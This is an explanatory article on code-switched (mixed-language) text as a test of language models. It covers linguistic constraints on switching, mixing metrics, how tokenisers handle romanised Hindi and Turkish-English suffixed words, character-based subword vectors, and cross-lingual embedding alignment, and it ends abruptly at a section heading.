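# Code-switched text as a stress test for language models: mixed-language embeddings and how they fail

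## What code-switched text is and why it tests a language model

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one conversation or sentence. It is common wherever people share more than one language. Most of it is spoken, but social media and messaging have brought a great deal of it into writing. Poplack (1980) studied twenty Puerto Rican residents of one block in East Harlem, New York, and took her title, *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL*, from a remark by one of them, Sally.

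The Spanish half means "and I finish in Spanish". To follow the sentence, a reader has to recognise *y* as the Spanish word for "and", and know that the *-o* in *termino* ("I finish") marks the subject as "I", since Spanish leaves the pronoun out here. The reader also has to apply *sometimes* to both halves. Only a reader who matches *in Spanish* with *en español* will notice the slip. Sally says she starts and finishes in Spanish, but she started this sentence in English. Poplack marked the slip with a *sic* and left readers to interpret it.

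### Kinds of mixing

Sally switched inside a sentence. Speakers also switch between sentences. *Re-evaluating the Word Token for Bilingual Speech Processing* (Pattichis, LaCasse and Torres Cacoullos, 2026) gives the example of a New Mexican who said *me trataron muy bien* ("they treated me very well") and continued in English, *the rent was cheap*. Some researchers use "code-switching" only for switches between sentences and call switches inside a sentence "code-mixing", as Ghosh, Ghosh and Das (2017) do in *Complexity Metric for Code-Mixed Social Media Text*. Many others use the two terms interchangeably.

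Poplack found that 53% of the switches by bilingual speakers fell inside a sentence, compared with 31% for speakers whose Spanish was much stronger than their English. She concluded that switching inside a sentence takes more skill than switching between sentences, because the speaker has to satisfy two grammars at once. *Fine-Tuning Cross-Lingual LLMs for POS Tagging in Code-Switched Contexts* (Absar, 2025) reports a similar difference for language models. Single-language text in both languages is enough to train a model for switches between sentences, but switches inside a sentence require mixed training data.

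Linguists often call the language that supplies a mixed sentence's grammatical frame the matrix language, and the language whose words or phrases speakers insert into that frame the embedded language. In *leo un magazine* ("I read a magazine"), Spanish is the matrix language and English the embedded one. Computational work usually treats the language with more words as the matrix language, an approximation that *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (Sitaram, Chandu and colleagues, 2019) reports as workable. By that count, English is the matrix language of Sally's sentence, seven words to four, although her Spanish clause takes none of its grammar from English.

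A borrowing is a word that one language has taken from another and now treats as its own. The line between borrowing and switching is hard to draw. In 1980 Poplack relied partly on pronunciation. She counted *magazine* in a Spanish sentence as a switch if the speaker pronounced it as English, and as Spanish if the speaker gave it Spanish sounds. She later gave this up. Poplack (2013), in *The second decade (1973–1983)*, holds that pronunciation varies too much to be the test and that grammar has to be used instead. By that test nearly all single foreign words are borrowings, even on first use, and she says she misclassified many of them in 1980. Written text doesn't show pronunciation anyway. An annotator who labels *magazine* as English because an English dictionary lists it records the word's origin, which may differ from how the speaker used it.

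Some words contain material from both languages. *Es posible que te mogueen* ("they might mug you") has a verb with an English root and a Spanish ending. Poplack counted *mogueen* as Spanish because the root had taken on Spanish sounds as well as Spanish grammar. Under her free morpheme constraint, a speaker may switch after any constituent except a bound morpheme, a piece of a word, such as *-ing*, that cannot stand alone. *Eat-iendo*, which joins an English root in its English pronunciation to the Spanish ending for "-ing", would break the rule, and she found nothing like it among 1,835 switches. Sankoff and Poplack make the same distinction between *run-eando*, which they mark as impossible, and *flipeando* ("flipping"), which they treat as a Spanish word. The corpora that Ghosh and colleagues used had a separate tag for words with a switch inside them. Whether or not *mogueen* counts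 as a switch, it is unlikely to be in the vocabulary of a model trained on standard English and standard Spanish. Absar writes that switching inside words leads to frequent out-of-vocabulary words.

### Where speakers switch

Under Poplack's equivalence constraint, speakers tend to switch languages where the word order is grammatical in both. One of her speakers said *I told him that pa' que la trajera ligero* ("I told him that so that he would bring it fast"). The constraint allows this switch because English and Spanish word order match at the boundary before *pa' que*. It doesn't allow a switch between the verb and pronoun in *told him*, because Spanish puts the pronoun first (*le dije*) and the switch would break the word order of one language or the other. *A car nuevo* also violates the constraint, because English puts such an adjective before the noun and Spanish puts it after. The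 phrase comes from a test sentence invented by a linguist, which all 26 of his Mexican American informants found unacceptable.

In Poplack's recordings, less than 1% of the switches violated the constraint, and most of those involved adjectives, as in *pechos flat* ("flat chests"). Later counts show the same pattern. Pattichis and colleagues cite a finding that, in Spanish and English noun phrases, speakers switch after the article, where the two languages share the same word order, four times as often as between adjective and noun, where the order often differs.

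The matrix language frame model, which the linguist Carol Myers-Scotton set out in the 1990s, gives the two languages unequal roles. The matrix language supplies the word order and the grammatical elements that tie the sentence together, such as the verb ending that agrees with the subject. The embedded language supplies content words, and sometimes whole phrases that keep their own internal grammar. One of Poplack's speakers said *las palabras heavy-duty* ("the heavy-duty words"). This fits the model when Spanish is the matrix language, because the English adjective follows the noun, as a Spanish one would here. *Las heavy-duty palabras* does not fit, because it uses English word order.

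Both accounts accept Sally's sentence, where the switch falls between two complete clauses, but they disagree about *las palabras heavy-duty*, which Poplack classed in 1980 as a violation of equivalence. She narrowed the dispute in 2013 by granting that insertion models cover most language mixing, because most of it consists of single words, which follow the grammar of the receiving language. She denied that these models cover the much rarer multiword switches, where the word order tends to suit both languages. She added that many of the counterexamples to her constraint are single words, and that few came from the speech of actual bilinguals. How well either account fits a collection of text therefore depends a good deal on how many of its foreign stretches are one word long.

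### Embeddings and word labels

A language model computes with numbers, so it represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Words with similar uses get similar lists. A static word vector is an embedding that stays the same in every sentence. A training program typically sets the numbers by going through a large body of text and adjusting them until a word's vector helps predict the words around it. Static vectors work badly for a string with two unrelated uses. *Once* is an English adverb and also the Spanish word for "eleven", and in a vocabulary that pools the two languages, both words share one static vector.

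A contextual embedding avoids this by depending on the sentence. Multilingual encoders such as mBERT, trained on 104 languages, and XLM-R, trained on 100, compute a word's vector each time it occurs, using the words around it, so *once* in *once upon a time* and *once* in *a las once* ("at eleven") get different vectors. In a mixed sentence, some of those words belong to the other language, so the vector for Sally's *termino* depends partly on *sometimes*, *I'll* and *start*.

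Much of the research on mixed text uses these vectors for sequence labelling, which means giving every word in a sentence a label. Three common labels are the word's language, its part of speech, and its role in a named entity such as a person or place. The constructed sentence *My cousin Maria Lopez vive en Nueva York* ("My cousin Maria Lopez lives in New York") can be labelled in all three ways.

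| Word | Language | Part of speech | Named entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| My | English | determiner | O |
| cousin | English | noun | O |
| Maria | name | proper noun | B-PER |
| Lopez | name | proper noun | I-PER |
| vive | Spanish | verb | O |
| en | Spanish | preposition | O |
| Nueva | name | proper noun | B-LOC |
| York | name | proper noun | I-LOC |

The last column follows the BIO scheme. B marks the first word of an entity, I marks a later word in the same entity, and O marks a word outside any entity. PER stands for person and LOC for location. Without the B, two names in a row would look like one.

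Absar's part-of-speech tagger has a typical design. A tokeniser splits the sentence into subwords, or fragments of words, and XLM-R computes a contextual embedding for each one. If a word has several fragments, the tagger averages their embeddings. A final layer scores every possible label for each word and converts the scores into probabilities, and the tagger predicts the most probable label. Training on hand-labelled sentences adjusts the weights of XLM-R and the final layer together.

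The simplest score for such a system is accuracy, the share of words with the right label. It can mislead where most words carry the same label, as they do in named entity recognition, where most words are O. F1 is stricter. It combines precision, the share of the system's predicted entities that are correct, with recall, the share of the true entities that the system found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

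Suppose a system labels *Maria* as a person, misses *Lopez*, and gets everything else in the table right. Seven of its eight entity labels are correct, so its accuracy is 87.5%. But an entity usually counts only if its whole extent is right, so the system has found one of the two entities, and one of its two predictions is correct. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. If a program that identifies languages scores 0.95 on English words, 0.95 on Spanish words and 0.20 on mixed-language words, its macro-F1 is 0.70. Its accuracy could still be close to 95%, because mixed-language words are rare.

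### Measuring how much a text mixes

Two collections of "code-switched" text may differ greatly in how much switching they contain, and several measures try to put a number on this. The most widely used is the Code-Mixing Index, which Björn Gambäck and Amitava Das proposed in 2014. Ghosh and colleagues give it as

CMI = 100 × (1 − max(w) / (n − u))

Here n is the number of tokens, u is the number of tokens that belong to no particular language, and max(w) is the number of words in the most-used language. If every token is language-independent, the index is zero. Sally's sentence has seven English words, four Spanish words and no language-independent tokens, so its index is 100 × (1 − 7/11) = 36.4. With two languages, the index cannot exceed 50.

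The index depends on how annotators label the words. In the sentence about Maria Lopez, four of the eight words are parts of names. If those four count as language-independent, two English and two Spanish words remain, and the index is 50. If an annotator labels all four as Spanish, the index is 25.

A further weakness is that the index ignores word order. Ghosh and colleagues compare two Bengali-English messages of six words each, three from either language. In *Ki post korcho? Public forum eta* ("What are you posting? This is a public forum") the writer changes language four times. In *It is painful je khelata harlam* ("It is painful that we lost the match") the writer does so once. Both messages score 50. The switch-point fraction separates them, because it divides the number of switches by the number of boundaries between words:

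switch-point fraction = switches / (n − 1)

The first message gets 4/5, or 0.8, and the second 1/5, or 0.2. Sally's sentence has one switch and ten boundaries, so it gets 0.1. Ghosh and colleagues combined this fraction with the share of minority-language words into a single "complexity factor". They expected programs to make more errors as mixing increases.

The I-index, or integration index, estimates the probability of a switch from one word to the next, usually over a whole corpus:

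I-index = (1 / (n − 1)) × the sum of S over all neighbouring pairs

S is 1 if the two words are in different languages and 0 if they are not. For a single sentence, this ratio equals the switch-point fraction, so Sally's sentence again scores 0.1. Natural speech tends to score lower. Pattichis and colleagues quote 6% for a Spanish-English corpus of 7,000 words and 2% for one of 500,000.

They also object to the denominator, which treats every gap between two words as an equally likely place to switch. In their New Mexican recordings, 88% of 9,375 switches fell at the edge of an intonation unit, a short stretch of speech with a single melodic contour. Dividing by all the gaps therefore includes thousands of places where speakers hardly ever switch, and it gives quite different speakers similar values. They propose counting by intonation unit instead, but this requires speech transcribed with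 its prosody, which tweets and chat messages don't have.

Papers also give the same name to different formulas. Absar's version of the Code-Mixing Index adds the number of switches to the number of minority-language words, with weights that sum to one, and divides by the length of the sentence. Khanuja, Dandapat and colleagues (2020), in *GLUECoS*, a benchmark for mixed text, describe the I-index as switches relative to language-dependent words, which suggests dividing by eleven here instead of ten. Sally's sentence then has these values:

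| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Code-Mixing Index, Ghosh and colleagues | 100 × (1 − 7/11) | 36.4 |
| Code-Mixing Index, Absar's form with equal weights, times 100 | 100 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) / 11 | 22.7 |
| Switch-point fraction | 1/10 | 0.10 |
| I-index over word boundaries | 1/10 | 0.10 |
| I-index as Khanuja and colleagues word it | 1/11 | 0.09 |

The Code-Mixing Index in GLUECoS is harder to explain. Khanuja and colleagues define it in words as a fraction of tokens, but they report values as high as 149.95. A fraction of tokens cannot exceed 100%, and neither can Absar's form, which is a weighted average of two quantities that are each below one. A corpus-level formula with more terms, such as one for the proportion of sentences that mix languages, could produce such values, but Khanuja and colleagues print no formula, and the one they used is unknown. Their values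 are not comparable with the 36.4 for Sally's sentence.

### What mixed text can test

Mixed text is a small but not negligible part of what people write. Sitaram and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.5% of tweets contain code-switching. Multilingual models still have trouble with it. Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions*, conclude from a survey of 327 studies that large multilingual models often do worse on mixed text than smaller models fine-tuned for the task. Mazumder and Anil (2026), in *A Two-Way Street*, cite drops in accuracy on mixed input across 18 languages.

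A low score on code-switched text does not by itself show that the switching caused the errors. Mixed text mostly comes from social media, where spelling is irregular, slang is common, and writers often use Latin letters for a language that has its own script. Any of these could cause errors in a model that handles switching well. A matched comparison, which tests the model on mixed and single-language versions of the same items, removes much of this doubt because only the mixing differs. A high score can also mislead if the training data included similar mixed sentences.

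Such tests are worth running because most models learn mainly from text in one language at a time, and, as Mazumder and Anil point out, monolingual data cannot show how two languages combine inside a sentence. English and Spanish texts show where speakers of each language put adjectives, but not what a bilingual does when the noun comes from one language and the adjective from the other. A model may therefore label *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish and finish in Spanish* and its full Spanish translation without an error, yet fail on Sally's version, where a Spanish clause continues a sentence that began in English.

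## How spelling, script and subwords distort mixed text

Before a language model processes a sentence, a tokeniser cuts it into subwords, each with its own vector in the model. Sally's sentence is split fairly well, because both of its languages use Latin letters and Poplack transcribed it in standard spelling. Tokenisers split much of the mixed text from South Asia badly, because many people type Hindi and Nepali in Latin letters, with no agreed spelling, instead of the usual Devanagari script. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 83% of the Hindi messages in a large set of WhatsApp queries to an Indian maternal health organisation were in Latin letters.

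### A romanised sentence in pieces

The data for *Shallow Parsing Pipeline for Hindi-English Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2016) includes the social media post *To tum divya bharti mandir marriage kendra ko donate karna*, which means "So you donate to the Divya Bharti temple marriage centre". *Marriage* and *donate* are English, Divya Bharti is a name, and the rest is Hindi.

The first word, Hindi *to*, means "so" here. Its Devanagari form (तो) is distinct from English, but in Latin letters it is spelled the same as the English preposition. The sentence's word for "to" is *ko*. As with *once* in English and Spanish, a model starts from one vector for both words and has to separate them by context. *PHINC* (2020), a collection of Hindi-English posts with English translations, lists *is*, *me* and *to* as ambiguous in this way, and *Challenges and Considerations with Code-Mixed NLP for Multilingual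 Societies* (2021) adds *us* and *the*. In Hindi these mean roughly "this" (*is*), "in" (*me*), "that" (*us*) and "were" (*the*), so these shared spellings include some of the most frequent words in both languages. Human annotators need the context too. Those who labelled the tweets for *Humor Detection in English-Hindi Code-Mixed Social Media Content* (2018) marked *is* as English where it was a verb and as Hindi where it meant "this".

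The last word, *karna* ("to do"), shows the spelling problem. Khullar and colleagues quote a message asking what one should and shouldn't do in the eighth month of pregnancy: *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye*. The writer spells the same verb *krna*, and spells the word for "what" first as *kya* and then as *ky*. *Challenges and Considerations* gives *jldi*, *jalde* and *jald* as variants of *jaldi* ("quickly"). *Towards Sub-Word Level Compositions for Sentiment Analysis of Hindi-English Code Mixed Text* (2016) has *bhut bdiya* for "very good", which a more careful typist would spell *bahut badhiya*.

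Romanisation can also merge words that the original script keeps apart. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) converted Nepali text to lower-case Latin letters by a fixed rule. The Nepali words for "also" (पनि) and "water" (पानी) both became *pani*. Merged spellings like this made up 13.8% of the running words in a sample of 1,233 sentences.

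Subword tokenisers handle all this poorly because their vocabularies depend on frequency. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in the training text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words therefore become single entries, while rare words stay split. mBERT uses a variant called WordPiece, with about 119,000 entries shared by all its languages. To split a word, the tokeniser takes the longest entry that matches its beginning, then repeats this with the remainder. The entries come from Wikipedia, where Hindi appears in Devanagari, so few romanised Hindi words have their own entry.

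*Code-Mix Sentiment Analysis on Hinglish Tweets* (2026) reports that this tokeniser splits *likhna* ("to write") into *li*, *##kh* and *##na*, where *##* marks a piece that continues a word. The tokeniser correctly separates the infinitive ending *-na*, which *karna* also has, but it breaks the Hindi stem *likh* into two pieces that have nothing to do with writing. The paper counts such splitting as an advantage because variants like *shukriya* and *shukria* ("thanks") can share pieces. That may hold for words that differ near the end, but *karna* and *krna* differ from the second letter, so they have little to share except the ending.

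Tokenisers routinely split words in the wrong place, even in standard script. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) tested nine tokenisers on Hindi and Marathi words in Devanagari that experts had helped to divide into stems and affixes. No tokeniser placed more than 35% of its word-internal cuts on one of those divisions. In *likhna*, one of the two cuts falls between stem and affix, which is a higher share.

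The number of subword pieces per word has fallen since mBERT. *Char2Subword* (Aguilar, McCann and colleagues, 2020) reports that mBERT's tokeniser increased the average length of 314 Hindi-English posts from 17.0 to 40.5 tokens. The average for Spanish-English tweets also doubled, from 12.1 to 25.7, so part of the increase comes from the noise of social media and not from romanisation. On the posts in *PHINC*, Arimbur and colleagues found that GPT-4o's tokeniser produced only 1.61 tokens per word, compared with 1.36 on the posts' English translations. The other tokenisers they tested ranged from 1.53 to 2.24 on the mixed posts.

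### Latin letters and Devanagari compared

Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) ran the best-known test of how much romanisation reduces accuracy. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, they trained mBERT to tag parts of speech and tested it on two versions of a Hindi-English corpus. One version leaves the Hindi words in Latin letters. In the other, annotators had converted them back to Devanagari. The sentences are the same, so this is a matched comparison of script. The table gives the percentage of words tagged correctly.

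| Training data for the tagger | Hindi in Devanagari | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi and English separately | 86.59 | 50.41 |
| Mixed Hindi-English | 90.56 | 85.64 |

With single-language training data, writing the Hindi in Latin letters instead of Devanagari lowered the score by 36 points. Switching itself did little damage. When the Hindi was in Devanagari, training on mixed sentences added only 4 points, and Pires and colleagues attribute part of that gain to the difference in the kind of text. When the Hindi was in Latin letters, training on mixed sentences added 35 points.

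A change of script alone did not cause the fall, because mBERT tagged Hindi in Devanagari with 91% accuracy after Pires and colleagues trained it to tag only Urdu, in Arabic script. But mBERT's original training text had included both Urdu and Hindi in those scripts, and nothing that looked like romanised Hindi. Pires and colleagues conclude that a model can transfer what it has learned to a kind of text only if it has had general training on that kind of text. They also cite an earlier tagger by Ball and Garrette, which had no contextual embeddings but had built-in information about transliteration. With single-language training data, it reached 77.40% on the romanised version, well above mBERT.

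The 36 points probably reflect more than the change of script. Converting a word to Devanagari usually also restores its standard spelling, so the comparison removes spelling variants such as *krna* and *karna* along with the Latin letters. The result also comes from only one corpus and one task, as Khanuja and colleagues pointed out a year later.

Large language models show a smaller gap, though on a different task. Khullar and colleagues asked eight of them to sort health messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information. On weighted F1, an average in which each label counts in proportion to its frequency, the five best models averaged between 1 and 8 points lower on romanised messages than on messages in native script. Since these were different messages from different people, they also had GPT-4o translate 453 English health prompts into six languages,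 each in both scripts. Scores were still 5.4 points lower on average for the romanised versions. Careless typing by users can't explain this gap, though any mistakes GPT-4o made in the romanised translations would contribute to it.

Converting the real messages back to native script recovered most of the loss. GPT-4o's score on romanised messages rose from 75.9 to 80.1, slightly above its 78.5 on messages that users had typed in native script. Qwen3-80B's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0, slightly below its 78.2 on messages typed in native script. Some of the remaining errors had little to do with comprehension. GPT-4o correctly described the message about the eighth month as a general inquiry about what to do or avoid, but classified it as too little information. It classified a similar question in Marathi script as non-emergency.

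Differences in token count do not account for this gap. Arimbur and colleagues compared the same Wikipedia passages in both scripts and found that Qwen2.5's tokeniser uses only 0.43 times as many tokens for Hindi in Latin letters as for Hindi in Devanagari, because it splits Devanagari almost into single characters. Sarvam-M, a model adapted to Indian languages, uses the same number for either. Yet both models did worse on romanised messages in the tests by Khullar and colleagues, Sarvam-M by nearly 7 points. Pant and colleagues adapted three small models to romanised Nepali, and the one whose tokeniser split words least, Gemma-2-2B with 2.72 tokens per word, did worst on every measure. This shows that a low token count is a poor guide to which model will do well, but not that splitting is harmless, since Gemma-2-2B is also the smallest of the three and had the least training text.

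The amount of this kind of text in a model's training data seems to matter more than the number of subwords a word is split into. A model can learn what *li*, *##kh* and *##na* mean together if they appear together often enough in its training data, but they hardly ever did in mBERT's.

Researchers' choice of script also affects published scores. Five of the seven Hindi-English datasets in the benchmark by Khanuja and colleagues write Hindi in Latin letters, and two use Devanagari. *Are Multilingual Models Effective in Code-Switching?* (Winata, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2021) converted all its Hindi to Devanagari before testing, because the multilingual models had learned Hindi in that script. But it took two rows of its results, for one version of mBERT and for Char2Subword, from Aguilar and colleagues, who used romanised Hindi. The Hindi-English scores in those two rows therefore come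 from a harder test than the scores around them.

### Subword vectors from characters

Char2Subword is meant to repair the splitting without retraining the whole model. Aguilar and colleagues replaced mBERT's table of subword vectors with a small network that computes a word's vector from its characters. The network is a transformer, like mBERT. It takes the characters in order, passes them through layers that relate each character to the others, and pools the result into a single vector.

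The network first learns to reproduce the vectors mBERT already has. For a subword with characters c and vector e, it outputs an estimate ê = f(c), and training reduces the sum of four penalties:

loss = cosine distance + Euclidean distance + neighbour loss + cross-entropy

Cosine distance is 1 − (e · ê) / (|e| |ê|), and it is zero when the two vectors point the same way. It ignores length. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine distance of zero although the second is twice as long, so the Euclidean distance has to penalise differences in length. The neighbour loss takes the k subwords n₁ to nₖ whose vectors lie closest to e, and compares their distances from e with their distances from ê:

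neighbour loss = (1/k) × the sum of (distance(e, nⱼ) − distance(ê, nⱼ))²

Cross-entropy compares ê with every vector in the table, turns the similarities into probabilities, and penalises a low probability for the correct subword.

Aguilar and colleagues measured success by how closely the neighbours of ê matched those of e. Cross-entropy alone gave an average precision of 58.1%, compared with 60.0% for all four penalties together. They then trained the network inside mBERT on ordinary Wikipedia text, with mBERT's upper layers frozen, and repeated the first stage. Precision rose to 82.4%.

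During the first stage, the program also added typing errors, making one small change at a time to subwords of more than four characters. It might repeat or drop a letter, swap two neighbours, hit a nearby key, change a letter's case or insert a punctuation mark. Dropping a letter turns *karna* into *krna*. The errors helped with *BUSINESS*, which mBERT's tokeniser splits into *B*, *US*, *INE* and *SS*. The character network placed the word closest to *ASEAN* and *RSS* without the added errors, and closest to *Business* and *business* with them.

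In use, the network can replace the table completely (the full mode) or handle only words missing from the vocabulary (the hybrid mode). In both modes, a word like *likhna* gets one vector instead of three. The hybrid mode did better on average, and Aguilar and colleagues attribute part of its gain on Hindi-English tagging to no longer splitting romanised Hindi words.

Tolerance of small spelling differences is a drawback where one letter separates two languages. Aguilar and colleagues found that many of the confusions between Spanish and English words involved similar spellings, such as English *pajamas* and Spanish *pijamas*. A network that works only from characters also cannot separate Hindi *to* from English *to*, because the characters are the same. Char2Subword gives *likhna* a single vector but has had little chance to learn what the word means, because its Hindi training text also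 came from Wikipedia, which is in Devanagari. *Switch Point biased Self-Training* (2021) argues more generally that training on Devanagari Hindi need not carry over to romanised text. In its tests, however, a character-based version of BERT outscored mBERT on every tagging dataset.

### English stems with Turkish suffixes

Turkish uses Latin letters and has a standard spelling, so mixed Turkish-English text shows how the languages combine within words without the complication of romanisation. Turkish builds long words by adding suffixes, and writers add them freely to English stems. *Influencerlarımız* consists of *influencer*, the plural *-lar* and *-ımız* ("our"). *Tweetlememesi* means "the fact that they do not tweet".

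For *TurEngMix*, Dogan, Nguyen-Le and Mendelsohn (2026) collected 5,549 posts from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site, and labelled the 15,012 tokens in 250 of them by hand. Each token has a language label and an entity label. The language labels mark 11,723 tokens as Turkish, 1,992 as English, 1,042 as parts of names, 189 as mixed-language words, 62 as ambiguous and 4 as belonging to other languages. Names with suffixes, such as *netflix'in* ("Netflix's"), are labelled as names rather than mixed-language words. A separate mark covers all 386 English-origin words with Turkish suffixes, including names. These words make up 2.6% of the tokens but occur in 66% of the labelled posts.

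Dogan and colleagues tested five models. They prompted GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B to label all 250 posts, once with no examples and once with three. They also trained three encoders: XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), BERTurk, which had learned from general Turkish text, and TurkishBERTweet, which had learned from Turkish tweets. They trained the encoders on 200 posts, used 25 more to choose the best version, and tested on the last 25. The table gives F1 for four of the language labels, and its GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B scores are from the prompt with three examples.

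| Model | Turkish | English | Mixed | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| BERTurk | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| TurkishBERTweet | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

Every model labelled ordinary Turkish and English words well, but none scored above 0.45 on words that mix the two. GPT-4o and Qwen often labelled words like *influencerlarımız* and *editleyip* (from "edit") as plain Turkish, especially when they had several suffixes. Both also labelled *Sony'nin* ("Sony's") as mixed when it should have been labelled a name. They made the same mistake with hyphenated English compounds such as *marketing-mix*, which contain no Turkish.

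Named entity recognition shows a similar contrast. GPT-4o mislabelled 19.7% of the 386 words with Turkish suffixes and 3.8% of all other tokens, while Qwen3-8B mislabelled 33.5% and 5.3%. Names with a suffix, such as *python'daki* ("in Python"), often went unrecognised. The encoders did poorly on entities in general, with macro-F1 scores from 0.08 to 0.18, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o. They did better when they only had to separate names from other words.

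The higher error rates on suffixed words may be due at least partly to names rather than suffixes. If the 189 mixed words are all among the 386 suffixed ones, then the remaining 197, about half, are parts of names, compared with only about 6% of the other tokens. Names are much harder to label than words that belong to no entity, with or without a suffix. Suppose GPT-4o mislabels 35% of names and 1.9% of everything else, and suffixes make no difference. Its error rate would then be 3.8% on the other tokens and about 19% on the suffixed ones, close to the figures that Dogan and colleagues report. Suffixes could still have a large effect, but measuring it would require comparing *Microsoft'un* with *Microsoft* in sentences that are otherwise alike.

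### Why mixed words score so low

The encoders most likely do badly on mixed words because these words are rare. Their scores closely follow the number of examples: they do well on Turkish and English, moderately on names, and badly on the 189 mixed words, and all three score zero on the ambiguous and other-language words, which are rarer still. If the mixed words are spread evenly, the encoders had about 157 to learn from and about 17 in the test posts. With so few test words, one more correct answer changes recall by about 6 points, so the differences between 0.00, 0.13 and 0.22 mean little. The training method may also have contributed, because when a word was split into several fragments, only the first carried the word's label, and in a mixed word that fragment normally belongs to the English stem.

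GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B did not learn from the labelled posts, so a shortage of labelled examples cannot explain their scores. The rarity of mixed words still lowers their F1, because even a small error rate on the other tokens sharply reduces precision. If a model wrongly labelled 1% of the remaining 14,823 tokens as mixed, it would produce 148 false positives, almost as many as there are mixed words to find.

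The labelling scheme accounts for some of their errors too. *Sony'nin* combines a foreign name with a Turkish suffix, and the prompt offered both "mixed" and "named entity" without saying which takes priority. A model that chooses "mixed" is penalised under both labels. Calling *influencerlarımız* Turkish is also defensible, by the same reasoning that led Poplack to count *mogueen* as Spanish. Dogan and colleagues had this problem with *videolar* ("videos"), which one annotator can reasonably call Turkish and another mixed.

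The two annotators agreed less on the mixed label than on Turkish or English. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.75 for mixed and 0.98 for each of the other two. But the second annotator labelled only 203 tokens. At the benchmark's overall rate, two or three of those would be mixed words, so the 0.75 is weak evidence that people find the label hard.

GPT-4o also helped to choose the posts. It kept only those in which it detected English, so it discarded some mixed posts whose English it had missed. In a check of 100 discarded posts, 22 mixed the two languages. This selection probably favors GPT-4o, so its score of 0.45 may be too high and its lead over Qwen3-8B may be smaller than it appears. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026, and newer models could score higher.

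Tokenisation is a plausible cause, but Dogan and colleagues did not isolate it, since they never gave the same model the same word split in two different ways. BERTurk, whose vocabulary comes from Turkish, should handle the suffixes well and still reached only 0.13. This is weak evidence against bad suffix splitting as the main cause, though BERTurk may still split the English stems badly. Dogan and colleagues suggest dividing words into stem and suffixes before labelling, or giving each part its own language label. The second method would mark *influencer* as English and *-larımız* as Turkish, with no need for a mixed label. If GPT-4o could do that reliably, most of its trouble with *influencerlarımız* would come from choosing the label.

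## Word vectors for two languages at once

To label Sally's sentence, a tagger needs vectors for both the English and the Spanish words. Ready-made static vectors exist for both languages, but when two sets are trained separately, each starts from random numbers, so *finish* and its Spanish translation *terminar* end up in unrelated places. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers working on mixed text mostly handled this by moving the two sets into one space, training a single set on mixed sentences, or letting the tagger learn how to combine the sets.

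### Rotating one language onto another

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, introduced MUSE, a widely used tool for moving two sets of vectors into one space. It looks for a matrix W that takes the vector x of a word in one language to a point Wx close to y, the vector of its translation. If a dictionary is available, the vectors of its source words form the columns of a matrix X, and the vectors of their translations form the matching columns of Y. The best W brings WX as close as possible to Y:

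W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖ = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ

The minimum is over orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a space without stretching it, so mapping the English word vectors preserves the distances between them. Finding the best such matrix is called the Procrustes problem. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a rotation or reflection U, a stretch Σ along the axes, and another rotation or reflection Vᵀ. The solution keeps U and Vᵀ and drops Σ.

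If vectors had only two numbers, *dog* might be at (1, 0) and *house* at (0, 1) in English, with *perro* at (0, 1) and *casa* at (−1, 0) in Spanish. The solution is a quarter turn, which moves any point (a, b) to (−b, a). An English word missing from the dictionary, such as *cat* at (0.9, 0.2), moves to (−0.2, 0.9). That helps only if *gato* is nearby, which requires Spanish words to be arranged around *perro* much as English words are arranged around *dog*. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) identifies the basis of the method as the assumption that the two spaces have nearly the same shape.

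MUSE can also start without a dictionary. A small network called the discriminator receives vectors of frequent words from both languages and estimates whether each one is a mapped source vector Wx or a target vector y. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart and adjusting W to make the discriminator fail. If the two sets of points have similar shapes, the discriminator does worst when W lays one set over the other. After each update, a small correction keeps W close to orthogonal.

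The result is a rough alignment, which works better for frequent words than for rare ones. The program therefore builds its own dictionary from frequent words, keeping a pair only if each word is the other's nearest neighbour, and applies the Procrustes solution to those pairs. Cosine similarity alone is a poor guide to the nearest neighbour, because some vectors, called hubs, are close to a great many others. Conneau and colleagues correct for this with a score they call CSLS:

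CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

Here r is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language, so subtracting r lowers a hub's score more than an isolated word's.

Conneau and colleagues tested MUSE on 1,500 words per language pair, with 200,000 candidate translations. From Spanish to English, the rough alignment ranked a correct translation first for 79.7% of the words. The Procrustes step raised this to 83.3%, slightly above the 82.9% they got with a 5,000-word dictionary. From English to Russian, the Procrustes step raised the score from 37.2% to 44.0%, still below the 51.7% they got with a dictionary.

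A tagger without language labels has to look up every word of mixed text in a single table, so the two vocabularies must be merged. In *Unsupervised Sentiment Analysis for Code-Mixed Data*, Yadav and Chakraborty (2020) averaged the two vectors of any string that occurs in both languages. The vector for *once*, which means "eleven" in Spanish, then falls halfway between the English and Spanish vectors and represents neither meaning well.

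### BiCCA, BiCVM and BiSkip

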